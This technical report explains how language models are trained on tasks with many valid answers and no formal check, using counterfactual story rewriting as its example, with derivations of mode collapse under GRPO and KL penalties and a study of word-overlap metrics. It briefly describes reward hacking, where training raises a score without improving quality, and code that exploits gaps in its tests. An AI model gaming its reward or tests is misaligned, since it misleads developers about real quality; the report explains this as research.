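# Training language models on tasks with several valid answers and no formal verification

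## What makes these tasks hard to train on

After a language model's initial training, developers improve it mainly by giving it good outputs to imitate or by scoring the outputs it writes itself. Both methods are simplest when a task has one right answer that a program can confirm, but many tasks are not like that. For example, a letter of condolence can be good in many different ways, and no procedure can prove that a particular letter is good.

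Counterfactual rewriting is a small, clean case of the problem. Someone changes one event in a text, and the model revises what follows so that it fits the change, while keeping whatever the change does not affect. Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*, introduced the task together with TimeTravel, a dataset of five-sentence stories that crowdworkers altered and rewrote. One of the stories, in paraphrase:

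1. Ana has recently given birth to a daughter.
2. She would like the girl to have pierced ears.
3. She takes the baby to a studio, where someone pierces them.
4. She puts tiny diamond studs in the holes.
5. Ana loves the earrings.

The changed event, in which Ana dislikes the idea of piercing, replaces the second sentence. The task is to keep the first sentence and rewrite the last three. In the crowdworker's ending, Ana decides against the trip to the studio, puts tiny diamond stickers on the baby's ears and loves the fake earrings. A second ending, invented for this report, also works. In it, Ana takes the baby to the studio, picks out a small bracelet, fastens tiny diamond charms to it and loves the bracelet. The two endings keep different details of the original story, the ears in the first and the studio in the second.

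Other endings fail. If the studio pierces the baby's ears after all, the ending contradicts the changed event. If Ana sells her house and moves to Peru, the ending is consistent but discards the rest of the story for no reason.

### Many answers, no check, and disagreement

These tasks have three properties that are easy to confuse. Several answers are valid, meaning they meet the task's requirements. There is no fixed check for whether an answer is valid. Readers also disagree about how good the valid answers are.

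The sum 17 + 25 has one valid answer, which a program can check. A task with many valid answers can also be scored by a program if each answer can be checked. In graph colouring, the task is to colour a set of points so that no two points joined by a line share a colour. A triangle has six valid colourings with three colours, and a program can give each of them full marks after checking the three lines. Writing a short story also has many valid answers, but no program can check them.

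A program that checks for keywords cannot reliably judge whether an ending fits a story. For Ana's story, a program that rejected every ending containing the word "pierced" would reject the crowdworker's ending, which uses the word to say what Ana decided not to do. It would also accept an ending in which the studio puts holes in the baby's ears. Judging whether an ending fits requires understanding the story, which is the ability that the training is supposed to improve.

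People can disagree about the quality of answers even when the answers can be formally verified. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) note in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that there are at least 200 known proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Software can check a fully formal proof, but mathematicians may still argue over which proof is the most illuminating. Other questions have a single right answer but no way to check it, such as how many people crossed London Bridge on a given day in 1750.

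Kirsten and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why a prompt has several valid answers. Some prompts leave out information that matters, as when a request for a good book doesn't mention the reader's age or taste. Others are clear enough but have very many good answers. Ana's story is of the second kind, so a more careful prompt would still leave more than one valid answer.

How fully an answer can be checked varies by task. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort tasks into eight categories along this scale. Naming one Spanish-speaking country has many possible answers, all of which can be verified. A design for a comfortable room that uses little energy can be partially verified, and creative writing cannot be verified. Counterfactual rewriting is arguably slightly easier to check than free fiction, because most readers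 would notice if a rewrite plainly contradicted the changed event.

### How training changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. Each training item comes with a reference text, a human-written answer, and training raises the probability that the model gives to it. For TimeTravel, Qin and colleagues maximise log p(human ending | original story, changed event), the sum of the log-probabilities of the ending's successive tokens (words or fragments of words). This makes the stickers more probable because they are in the reference text. The objective contains no information that the bracelet, which is not in the reference text, would have been just as good.

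In reinforcement learning the model writes its own outputs, and training pushes it towards those that score higher. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a widely used method of this kind. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose the model writes four endings for Ana, with these made-up scores:

| Ending | Score | Score minus the average of 0.5 |
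|---|---|---|
| Stickers on the ears | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Bracelet from the studio | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Ana moves to Peru | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| The studio pierces the ears after all | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The update raises the probability of the tokens in the sticker and bracelet endings and lowers it for those in the other two endings. The further an ending's score is from the average, the stronger the effect. A cap on how much change counts within one step keeps the update small. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, which only subtracts the average. The original GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, which affects the size of the changes but not their direction.

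Only differences between scores affect training, so the model learns nothing when all four endings score the same. Training can also make a valid ending less likely. If the other three endings had all scored 0.9, the average would have been 0.85, and training would have made the bracelet ending less likely because it scored 0.7, although nothing is wrong with it. This is one possible cause of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the valid answers.

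Many training runs add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. (Papers call it the reference policy, which has nothing to do with reference texts.) In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for checkable tasks, training maximises

average score − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

The KL term, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p_trained / p_start) over the trained model's own outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and β sets how heavily differences are penalized. If training has made an ending eight times as probable as it was at the start, the natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.08, so with β = 0.05 the penalty takes about 0.10 off that ending's score. The larger β is, the less training on the score moves the model away from its original behavior,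 good or bad.

GRPO runs the same way whether the score comes from a perfect check or a poor guess.

### Where the score comes from

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check, such as whether an answer matches a known one or whether a program passes its tests, and is usually 1 or 0. Ana's story has no such check, and researchers have tried several substitutes for tasks like it.

The oldest are overlap metrics, which count the wording that an output shares with a reference text. BLEU counts shared runs of words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. In the crowdworker's version, which serves as the reference, the last sentence is "Ana loved the fake earrings." The alternative "Ana loved the bracelet" matches three of its five words. The old last sentence, "Ana loved the earrings", matches four, so on this line copying the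 original story scores higher than a valid rewrite.

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs. In one set-up in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the judge rates an answer from 1 to 10, and training uses the rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Motwani and colleagues instead have the judge compare outputs in pairs, and they score each output by the share of its rivals it beats. Among four endings, one that wins two of its three comparisons scores 2/3. The judge only has to pick the better of two endings, without rating either in absolute terms.

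Developers train reward models on preference data, typically pairs of outputs with a record of which one people chose. A reward model can return just a number or written reasons. Gunjal and colleagues warn that such models tend to learn superficial features, such as length and formatting. This can lead to reward hacking, where training raises the score without improving the quality that the score should measure.

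A rubric is a written list of criteria for the judge to apply. Gunjal and colleagues give each criterion a weight, and an answer's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight. An invented rubric for Ana's story, using their weights, could have three criteria: the ending respects her dislike of piercing (1.0), it keeps what the change does not affect (0.7), and it reads smoothly (0.3). The Peru ending meets the first and third, so it scores 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. If a rubric has only one criterion and a program can test it, the score is a verifiable reward. But a language model still has to judge whether an ending meets each of Ana's criteria, so the rubric only divides one judgement into smaller, visible ones.

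Information can also go into the prompt as an in-context signal. A user might show the model two other altered stories with their human-written endings before presenting Ana's, or give it written feedback on a first attempt. This changes the output but not the weights, so the effect ends once that information is removed from the prompt.

### Why checkable tasks moved first

A fixed check takes little compute and returns the same verdict every time, so a model can attempt a problem thousands of times and receive a usable score for each attempt. Karpathy, an AI researcher, describes this as the extent to which an AI can "practice". A fixed check also avoids the errors a reward model can make. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the remaining weakness is that an output can pass the check without being correct, such as code that exploits gaps in its tests.

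When developers train on human preferences, they must estimate a hidden standard of quality from noisy comparisons. When they train with a check, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, the main difficulty is finding the rare outputs that succeed. More computing power directly helps find those outputs, but it does much less to fix a mistaken estimate of the standard, because trying more outputs doesn't correct the estimate.

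Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, states this pattern as a rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, in direct proportion. Verifiability has no unit, so "proportion" is best read loosely, but the rule describes mathematics and programming well. Researchers' choice of data reinforces it. *How2Everything* (2026), a collection of how-to procedures for evaluating and training models, excludes open-ended creative tasks because the difference between good and bad answers to them is more a matter of taste than of identifiable errors. The exclusion is reasonable for that collection's purpose, but when many datasets leave out creative tasks, there is less data for training models on them.

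Training may still be possible without a fixed check. Motwani and colleagues start from the idea that a model can recognise the better of two stories more easily than it can write one that good. If so, the model's own comparisons could provide a useful score.

### How much real use is open-ended

Motwani and colleagues say that 56.4% of real use is open-ended, citing a study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and a Harvard economist. They do not show how they got this figure. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary of the study, reports that 28.3% of messages were for practical guidance and 28.1% were for writing. Motwani and colleagues almost certainly added these two percentages to get 56.4%.

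The figure therefore combines two topics, practical guidance and writing, and doesn't measure how many requests lack a check. In the finer breakdown in *How2Everything*, practical guidance includes tutoring (10.2%), some of which must concern problems with one right answer. Writing includes translation (4.5%) and edits or critiques of text that the user supplies (10.6%), the closest category to counterfactual rewriting. Fiction accounts for 1.4%. The total excludes conversations about relationships (1.9%), which surely have no fixed check. It therefore supports an estimate of about "roughly half" and nothing much more precise.

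It also covers only consumer accounts on one product, from May 2024 to July 2025. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), practical guidance and writing are still among the leading uses, along with seeking information. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) cautions that data from individual accounts leave out enterprise use and so probably underrepresent technical work. The same caution applies to the older figures.

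*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) studies WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of a third-party chatbot agreed to share. It classes more than a third of them as fiction, using a broad definition that includes roleplay and erotica. But 2% of the users in that fiction subset produced over 80% of its conversations, so the share is weak evidence of what a typical user does.

Kirsten and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500 short English questions from WildChat, and it marked 377 of them (75%) as having more than one valid answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) filtered WildChat separately and found a similar share, with 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed-ended ones. Some questions with several valid answers can still be checked. GPT-4o judged that 288 of the 377 had a finite number of valid answers, and responses to many of those might be checked against a list.

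### The kinds of study

Research on these tasks uses seven designs, and each answers a different question.

| Design | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | What does a training objective favour when several answers are equally good? | Whether real models meet the assumptions |
| Annotation study | How much do people's answers vary, and how far do readers agree about them? | Whether a model can learn from those answers |
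| Controlled comparison | Which training signal makes the difference when all else is equal? | Whether the result holds for other models and tasks |
| Prompting experiment | What can a model do with better information and the same weights? | Whether training would make the gain last |
| Reinforcement learning experiment | Does training on a given score improve the outputs by some independent measure? | Which part of the set-up caused the gain, unless the experiment varies the parts separately |
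| Test of evaluators | Does a metric, judge or reward model agree with human readers? | Whether the agreement survives once a model trains against it |
| Sampling study | How much of the range of valid answers does a model produce? | Why the range is narrow, and whether the answers are good |

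## What the mathematics says when several answers are right

The optimum of a training objective is the set of probabilities a model would end up with if training worked perfectly. Some objectives have an optimum that spreads probability over many valid answers. Others have one that concentrates it on a few, and then more computing power only brings the model closer to that narrow result.

The derivations need only a few possible answers, so each letter stands for a whole ending of Ana's story. A is the ending with the stickers, B is the one with the bracelet, and C is the invalid one in which the studio pierces the baby's ears after all.

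### Imitating people

Suppose that people who rewrite Ana's story choose A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If a model writes A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, the average log-probability that it gives to the human answers is

0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p).

Supervised fine-tuning maximises this average. With natural logarithms, the average peaks at −0.673 when p = 0.6. An even split scores −0.693, and a model that writes A 90% of the time scores −0.984. A model that always writes A scores minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to an answer that people do write.

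The result holds for any number of answers. The average log-probability equals a constant minus KL(people ‖ model), so it is highest when the two distributions match. A model therefore does best on the supervised fine-tuning objective when it gives each answer as often as people do.

That distribution includes people's mistakes. If 3% of crowdworkers wrote C, the ideal model would also write it 3% of the time. In practice, a training item often has only one reference text, so the model has to infer the 60:40 split from similar stories. Still, the optimum implies that fine-tuning should correct too much variety as well as too little. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs could be less or more varied than the target texts, depending on the model and dataset, and that fine-tuning could move them towards the target from either side.

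### Probability or its logarithm

Some reinforcement learning methods let the model reason first and then reward it according to how probable the reference text is, given that reasoning. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards based on the log-probability with rewards based on the plain probability. The two have different optima.

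If the reasoning is left out, the log-probability reward is the same as the fine-tuning objective above, so its optimum is again 60:40. The plain probability gives

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is a straight line, so the best choice is at one end. Matching people scores 0.52, and always writing A scores 0.60.

When the reward is the plain probability of the reference text, it equals the chance that the model reproduces that text exactly. Someone guessing which ending a random crowdworker wrote should always guess the most common one, even if it makes up only 1% of the total. In the same way, the reward favours a model that writes only the most popular answer, which is harmless when there is one right answer but not when there are many.

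Plain probability works even worse as a reward when answers are long. If a model gives each token of a 50-token ending a probability of 0.3, the whole ending has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻²⁷. Doubling that probability barely changes the plain-probability reward, but it raises the log-probability reward by 0.69. Consistent with this, Kwiatkowski and colleagues' models learned little or nothing from the plain-probability reward on long answers, while the log-probability reward did about as well as supervised fine-tuning.

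The log-probability reward also has a problem when the model reasons before it answers. Suppose a model settles on A in its reasoning 60% of the time and on B 40% of the time, then writes the chosen ending with probability 0.99. It would produce each ending almost exactly as often as people do, yet its average reward would be about −2.2, well below the optimum of −0.673. Nearly half the time, the model would settle on a different ending from the one in the reference text, and the reference's probability would drop to 0.01. The model can reach the optimum only if its reasoning leaves the choice between A and B open.

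### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Most reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks scores the model's own outputs instead. With the penalty for drifting from the starting model, training maximises the average score minus β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model). Write π0(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, and R(y) for the answer's score, or reward. The optimum is then

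π*(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by a constant Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one step. Rearranging the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(trained model ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, and the second is at its best, zero, when the trained model equals π*.

The formula is well known. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use it to ask whether the optimum is varied in the first place. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and leaves

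π*(A)/π*(B) = π0(A)/π0(B) × exp((R(A) − R(B))/β).

Suppose the starting model writes A with probability 0.50, B with 0.05 and C with 0.45. The optimum then depends on the scores and β as follows.

| Scores for A, B, C | β | A | B | C | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 10:1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00004 | 10:1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.09 | almost 0 | 10:1 |
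| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00004 | 27:1 |
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.01 | 0.999995 | 0.000005 | almost 0 | 220,000:1 |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.0001 | 3.7:1 |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | almost 0 | 1:2,200 |

When A and B score the same, training removes the invalid ending but leaves the 10:1 ratio between the valid ones unchanged. Weakening the penalty doesn't change this ratio, because the penalty's coefficient, β, cancels out when the scores are equal. The bracelet ending stays rare only because the starting model rarely wrote it.

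Unequal scores are more worrying for fiction, because a judge will seldom give two good endings exactly the same score. A gap of 0.1 could easily be noise, but at β = 0.01 it nearly eliminates B. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β, and at that value the same gap multiplies the ratio by more than 10⁴³.

In the last two rows, the judge prefers the rarer ending, B. A large β, meaning a strong penalty, still leaves the familiar A more likely, while a small β gives B almost all the probability. The two endings are equally likely only when β = 0.1/log 10, or about 0.043. A developer could hardly find one β that balances every pair of valid endings.

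Whether any of this counts as mode collapse depends on the definition. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum, points out that it gives every answer some probability as long as the starting model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. In the fifth row of the table, B keeps some probability, but a user would have to request about 220,000 endings to see it once. GX-Chen and colleagues set a stricter standard, that all high-scoring answers should have a high probability. Their standard is more useful for anyone who wants varied stories.

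Reversing the divergence does not solve the problem either. Penalising KL(starting model ‖ trained model) has a reputation for preserving variety, because it punishes a model heavily for abandoning anything that the starting model used to write. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

β · π0(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. With equal scores and β = 0.1, A, B and C get about 0.87, 0.09 and 0.04, so the 10:1 ratio survives here too. If B scores 0.9, the ratio becomes about 28:1, and at β = 0.01 about 210:1. That is far milder than 220,000:1, but it still concentrates on A. The distinction matters in practice because, as GX-Chen and colleagues note, GRPO may have been estimating this reversed penalty by accident.

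### Rescaling the rewards

If the optimum is too narrow, one remedy is to change the scores until it isn't. GX-Chen and colleagues choose a threshold for good answers and, among those that reach it, take the one that the starting model finds most probable as an anchor. Every other good answer y then gets a new score:

new score = R(anchor) + β × (log π0(anchor) − log π0(y)).

In the example with scores of 1, 1 and 0, the anchor is A. B's new score is 1 + 0.1 × log 10, or about 1.23, and C's score stays at 0. The optimum becomes 0.50 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.00002 for C. If the judge had given B 0.9 and the threshold were 0.8, B's new score would still be 1.23, so the method also discards small differences between good answers. At β = 0.01, a score of 1.023 would be enough to make B as probable as A.

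The largest test on open-ended requests used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with prompts from WildChat and a reward model as the scorer. Such scores have no natural threshold, so GX-Chen and colleagues set one at an upper percentile of each batch. On separate test prompts, the rescaled versions (one for each direction of the penalty) scored 1.45 and 1.60 under a second reward model, against 1.32 for ordinary GRPO. They averaged 4.14 and 4.62 distinct answers, against 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 before training, with standard errors of about 0.25. On a measure of variety in meaning, however, they scored no higher than GRPO and remained below the model's level before training. The gain in quality, as scored by the second reward model, is clearer than the gain in variety.

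The method has two limitations for stories. An invalid ending that the judge wrongly scores above the threshold gets the same share as the valid ones, so the judge's errors matter more than before. The method also equalises individual texts, whereas a reader cares about ideas. There may be thousands of ways to word the sticker ending and only hundreds to word the bracelet ending, so treating texts equally could still produce mostly sticker endings.

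### When raters prefer the familiar

The calculations so far treat the scores as independent of the starting model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, which takes its name from a prompting method, argue that scores learned from human preferences are not. People tend to like text that is easy to process and fits their expectations, and a language model trained on a huge body of text gives such text a high probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward as

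R(y) = true quality + α × log π0(y),

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The weight α measures the raters' bias towards typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π0(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality/β).

Training now raises the starting probabilities to a power above 1, which widens the gap between common and rare answers. If A and B are equally good and α equals β, the power is 2 and the ratio of their probabilities goes from 10:1 to 100:1. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, since it would reproduce the raters' bias. The effect is strongest when answers are equal in true quality, as valid endings often are.

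To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more typical response was rated as more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5. When the difference in typicality rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, a response's predicted chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness lowered the estimates to 0.46 and 0.49.

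A simpler test covered four more preference datasets and five smaller base models. The models assigned the preferred response the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of those datasets, so not all of this evidence concerns human taste.

The direction of the bias is well supported, but the estimate of α = 0.57 should not go straight into the exponent, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole text. Using it directly with β = 0.1 would give a power of 6.7 and turn a ratio of 10:1 into about five million to one. For two endings of 50 tokens each, the weight on the total would be 0.57/50, or about 0.011. The 10:1 ratio would then become only about 13:1 at β = 0.1, and about 140:1 at β = 0.01.

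Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. A response may be more typical because it is clearer, and clarity is a good reason to find it helpful. HelpSteer covers responses from an assistant, and readers of fiction may like predictable writing less.

### What happens on the way to the optimum

Some training runs drop the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, warned that maximising reward alone turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. If answer A scores 1 and answer B scores 0.9, the optimal policy is to always write A. If they tie, any split between them earns the same reward. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that when every correct answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, any split among the correct answers is optimal, from complete collapse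 onto one answer to a perfectly even spread. The split a model learns then depends on the training process.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it ends up collapsed. They study a model that chooses from a fixed list of outcomes, with a separate adjustable number behind each one, and that climbs the average reward in tiny steps without any sampling noise. They show that

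rate of change of log(p_A/p_B) = p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B,

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. If A and B have the same reward, they have the same advantage, and the more probable one pulls ahead because its advantage counts for more. It then counts for more still in the next step.

Under this equation, the ratio of A to B in the running example grows from 10:1 to about 80:1 as C falls from 45% to 1%, and to about 260:1 by the time C reaches 0.1%. The growth slows because, once almost every output is valid, A and B have hardly any advantage over the average.

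Sinha and colleagues claim more than their equation shows when they say that collapse is unavoidable whatever the optimisation algorithm, and that entropy bonuses (rewards for spreading probability widely) and KL penalties only oppose it. A KL penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum keeps the 10:1 ratio when rewards are equal, as the table shows. The algorithm also matters. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) describe GRPO with a different idealised update, in which the probabilities of answers with equal scores grow at the same percentage rate, so the ratio of A to B never changes. In the same framework, fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers makes it collapse onto one of them, while direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, pushes equally preferred answers towards equal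 probabilities.

Neither idealisation fits a real language model closely. Its endings all depend on the same weights rather than on separate adjustable numbers, so a change that makes one bracelet ending more likely will probably affect many others.

Real training also works from small samples, and the two accounts agree about their effect. A bracelet ending with probability 0.05 appears in only 19% of groups of four endings. In the other 81%, it cannot be rewarded, and it loses probability whenever the sticker ending gains some. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar liken the process to genetic drift, in which one of several equally fit variants takes over a small population by chance. In a toy experiment by Lochab and colleagues, GRPO started with equal probabilities for all the correct outputs and still collapsed onto whichever one the first samples happened to favour.

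An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows both influences in a language model. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. In most, that number was 1, which the starting model already produced more often. The optimum keeps the starting ratio, so it does not predict that 2 should vanish. It also cannot explain any run that settled on 2, whereas sampling noise can. With rescaled rewards, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

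Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, separate the two causes. In their toy problem with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, GRPO with any positive penalty kept both regions, as its optimum predicts. In self-distillation, a copy of the model is shown one correct answer and guides the model's own attempts. This method collapsed onto one region at every penalty strength. Its optimum can be narrower than the starting model because the guide favours attempts that resemble the answer it was shown, which is usually a common one.

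As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. In their idealised model, the probabilities then settle in proportion to the rewards, so rewards of 1, 1 and 0 lead to probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. On three reasoning tasks with finite, checkable sets of answers, a 4-billion-parameter model recovered between 10% and 32% of the valid answers with GRPO, and between 44% and 90% with their method.

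The method would be harder to apply to stories because it estimates an outcome's probability by counting how often it occurs in the sampled group, and two sampled stories are almost never identical. Every story would count as a new outcome, so every reward would be multiplied by the same number and the correction would disappear. Someone would first have to decide which stories count as the same. Proportional shares also work badly with a judge's graded scores. If a thousand poor endings each scored 0.3, they would together get over 99% of the probability, leaving less than 1% for A and B.

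### Which answers are valid

All of these results take the scores as given. C disappeared from the examples only because it scored 0. Suppose a judge misses the contradiction in C and, because its prose is fluent, scores it 1.0, while A and B each score 0.9. At β = 0.1 the optimum puts 69% of the probability on C, and at β = 0.01 it puts more than 99.99% there. Training on human reference texts avoids this particular problem, because the ideal imitator writes C only as often as people do.

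## Human rewrites of short stories and the failure of word-overlap scores

TimeTravel provides human-written endings for counterfactual story rewriting, and overlap metrics score a model's ending by comparing it with these. People also rated the endings, allowing a test of whether endings that resemble a human rewrite are better. The overlap scores had a slight negative correlation with ratings of how well an ending fit the changed event.

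### How crowdworkers built TimeTravel

Qin and colleagues started from ROCStories, a collection of about 98,000 five-sentence stories about everyday life. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to rewrite the stories in two steps. First, one worker changed the second sentence for $0.24. The new sentence had to stay on the topic of the old one, allow a coherent story to follow from the first sentence, and make at least one of the last three sentences no longer fit. Then a second worker edited the last three sentences as little as possible until the story made sense again, for $0.36. Before editing, the second worker checked the new sentence against the requirements. If it failed, the second worker wrote a replacement, and a different worker edited the ending.

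The result was 29,849 rewritten endings. The 16,752 training items have one each, the 1,871 validation stories have three each, and the 1,871 test stories have four each. Another 80,115 changed events have no rewritten ending. (The paper also gives this number as 81,407, but 80,115 is the one that fits its table.)

In the stories with several endings, valid answers can differ widely. One such story appears in Ecosyste.ms' *Dataset and code for "Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation"*, a copy of the notes that accompany the data. In the original, Neil visits Limerick, sees the large and lovely River Shannon, and agrees with the locals that it is beautiful. Workers rewrote the ending to fit a changed event, in which Limerick is the ugliest city he has ever seen. One worker made the river small and lonely. Another only added "However" to the start of the old ending. A third had Neil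 decide that Limerick wasn't so ugly after all.

### What the raters found

Qin and colleagues tested 14 variants of GPT and two sizes of GPT-2, early OpenAI language models. Three variants had no further training, three were trained on the original stories, and three were trained on the original stories plus the changed events. These nine generated a new ending from only the first sentence and the changed event, without the old ending. Two more were trained to reproduce the old ending with the second sentence hidden, and then received the changed event in its place. The last three were trained on the human rewrites with supervised fine-tuning.

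For each variant, crowdworkers rated 100 endings from 1 to 3, with two workers per ending. They also rated human endings for the same 100 stories. They judged whether each ending keeps the details of the first sentence (the premise), whether its plot is relevant to the old plot, and whether it respects the change. Agreement between raters averaged 0.42 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The table gives the results for the medium-sized GPT-2 and for people, along with two overlap metrics scored from 0 to 100.

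| Source of the endings | Premise kept | Plot kept | Change respected | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.44 | 1.62 | 2.05 | 1.5 | 19.4 |
| Trained on original stories | 2.58 | 1.79 | 2.07 | 4.1 | 24.1 |
| Trained on original stories and changed events | 2.40 | 1.65 | 1.95 | 4.0 | 24.4 |
| Trained to reproduce old endings | 2.78 | 2.60 | 1.66 | 76.6 | 71.4 |
| Trained on human rewrites | 2.75 | 2.62 | 1.82 | 76.6 | 74.4 |
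| People | 2.83 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 65.1 | 68.6 |

Only people did well on both the plot and the change. The model variant that best respected the change scored 2.07 and was trained on original stories, with no human rewrites. The variant trained on rewrites scored 1.82. This does not quite show that the rewrites did harm, because the 2.07 variant had an easier task. It was not given the old ending, so it could continue from the changed event in any direction, and its low plot rating reflects that. When raters directly compared how well the two variants respected the change, they preferred the one trained on original stories in 38.5% of cases and the one trained on rewrites in 19%. In about 40%, they found both equally bad.

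In one story, the narrator asks Carly for a date, reaches her voicemail and texts her that they should talk soon. In the changed version, Carly says that they should just stay friends. The model trained on human rewrites mistakenly kept the old ending and inserted the new phrase into it: "I texted her that we should just stay friends soon."

The size of the gap between people and models depends on who does the rating. In *Sketch and Customize* (Hao, Pang and colleagues, 2021), four annotators rated endings for 100 test stories on similar questions. Endings written by people scored 2.22 for consistency with the change, and those from a GPT-2 model trained on the rewrites scored 1.99. People also scored higher in 2019, but by 0.70 instead of 0.23.

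All of these models are long obsolete, so their ratings don't indicate what current models can do. The findings about metrics remain more relevant, because they depend mostly on how much of a story a good rewrite leaves unchanged.

### The scores that favoured copying

The three variants trained on human rewrites scored between 76.6 and 80.1 on BLEU-4, while people scored 65.1. The original GPT trained on the rewrites scored highest of all, but raters gave it 1.46 for respecting the change, the lowest rating of the 14.

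Qin and colleagues calculated the correlation between each metric and the human ratings across 800 individual endings for validation stories, 300 written by people and 100 from each of the five medium GPT-2 variants. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises.

| Metric | Premise kept | Plot kept | Change respected |
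|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.26 | 0.68 | −0.18 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.75 | −0.14 |
| Word Mover's Similarity | 0.27 | 0.58 | −0.03 |
| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The last two metrics are meant to compare meaning. Word Mover's Similarity represents each word as a point in a space of meanings and measures how far the words of one text are from those of the other. BERTScore also compares representations of words, but it takes them from BERT, a language model, so they reflect each word's context. BERTScore was the only one of the four with a positive correlation on all three questions, but a correlation of 0.11 is very weak. It accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ratings, whereas ROUGE-L accounts for 56% of the variation in the plot ratings. BERTScore also ranked 10 of the 14 variants above people.

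Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026), in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, cite the 2019 correlations as a reason to use an LLM judge instead of scoring against reference texts. They report that the judge's scores have an average correlation of 0.30 with human ratings, compared with 0.17 for BERTScore. However, an average over several questions can hide a poor result on one of them. ROUGE-L's three correlations in the table average 0.31, even though one is negative.

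### Why a copy scores so well

A good rewrite keeps most of the words, so the original ending is already close to any human rewrite. In an example from Hao and colleagues, John and Bill join a scavenger hunt at their school, go from classroom to classroom for clues, and win. In the changed version, the hunt takes place in the woods. The human-written ending, which serves as the reference text, has 20 words and differs from the original only by replacing "classroom" with "tree" twice.

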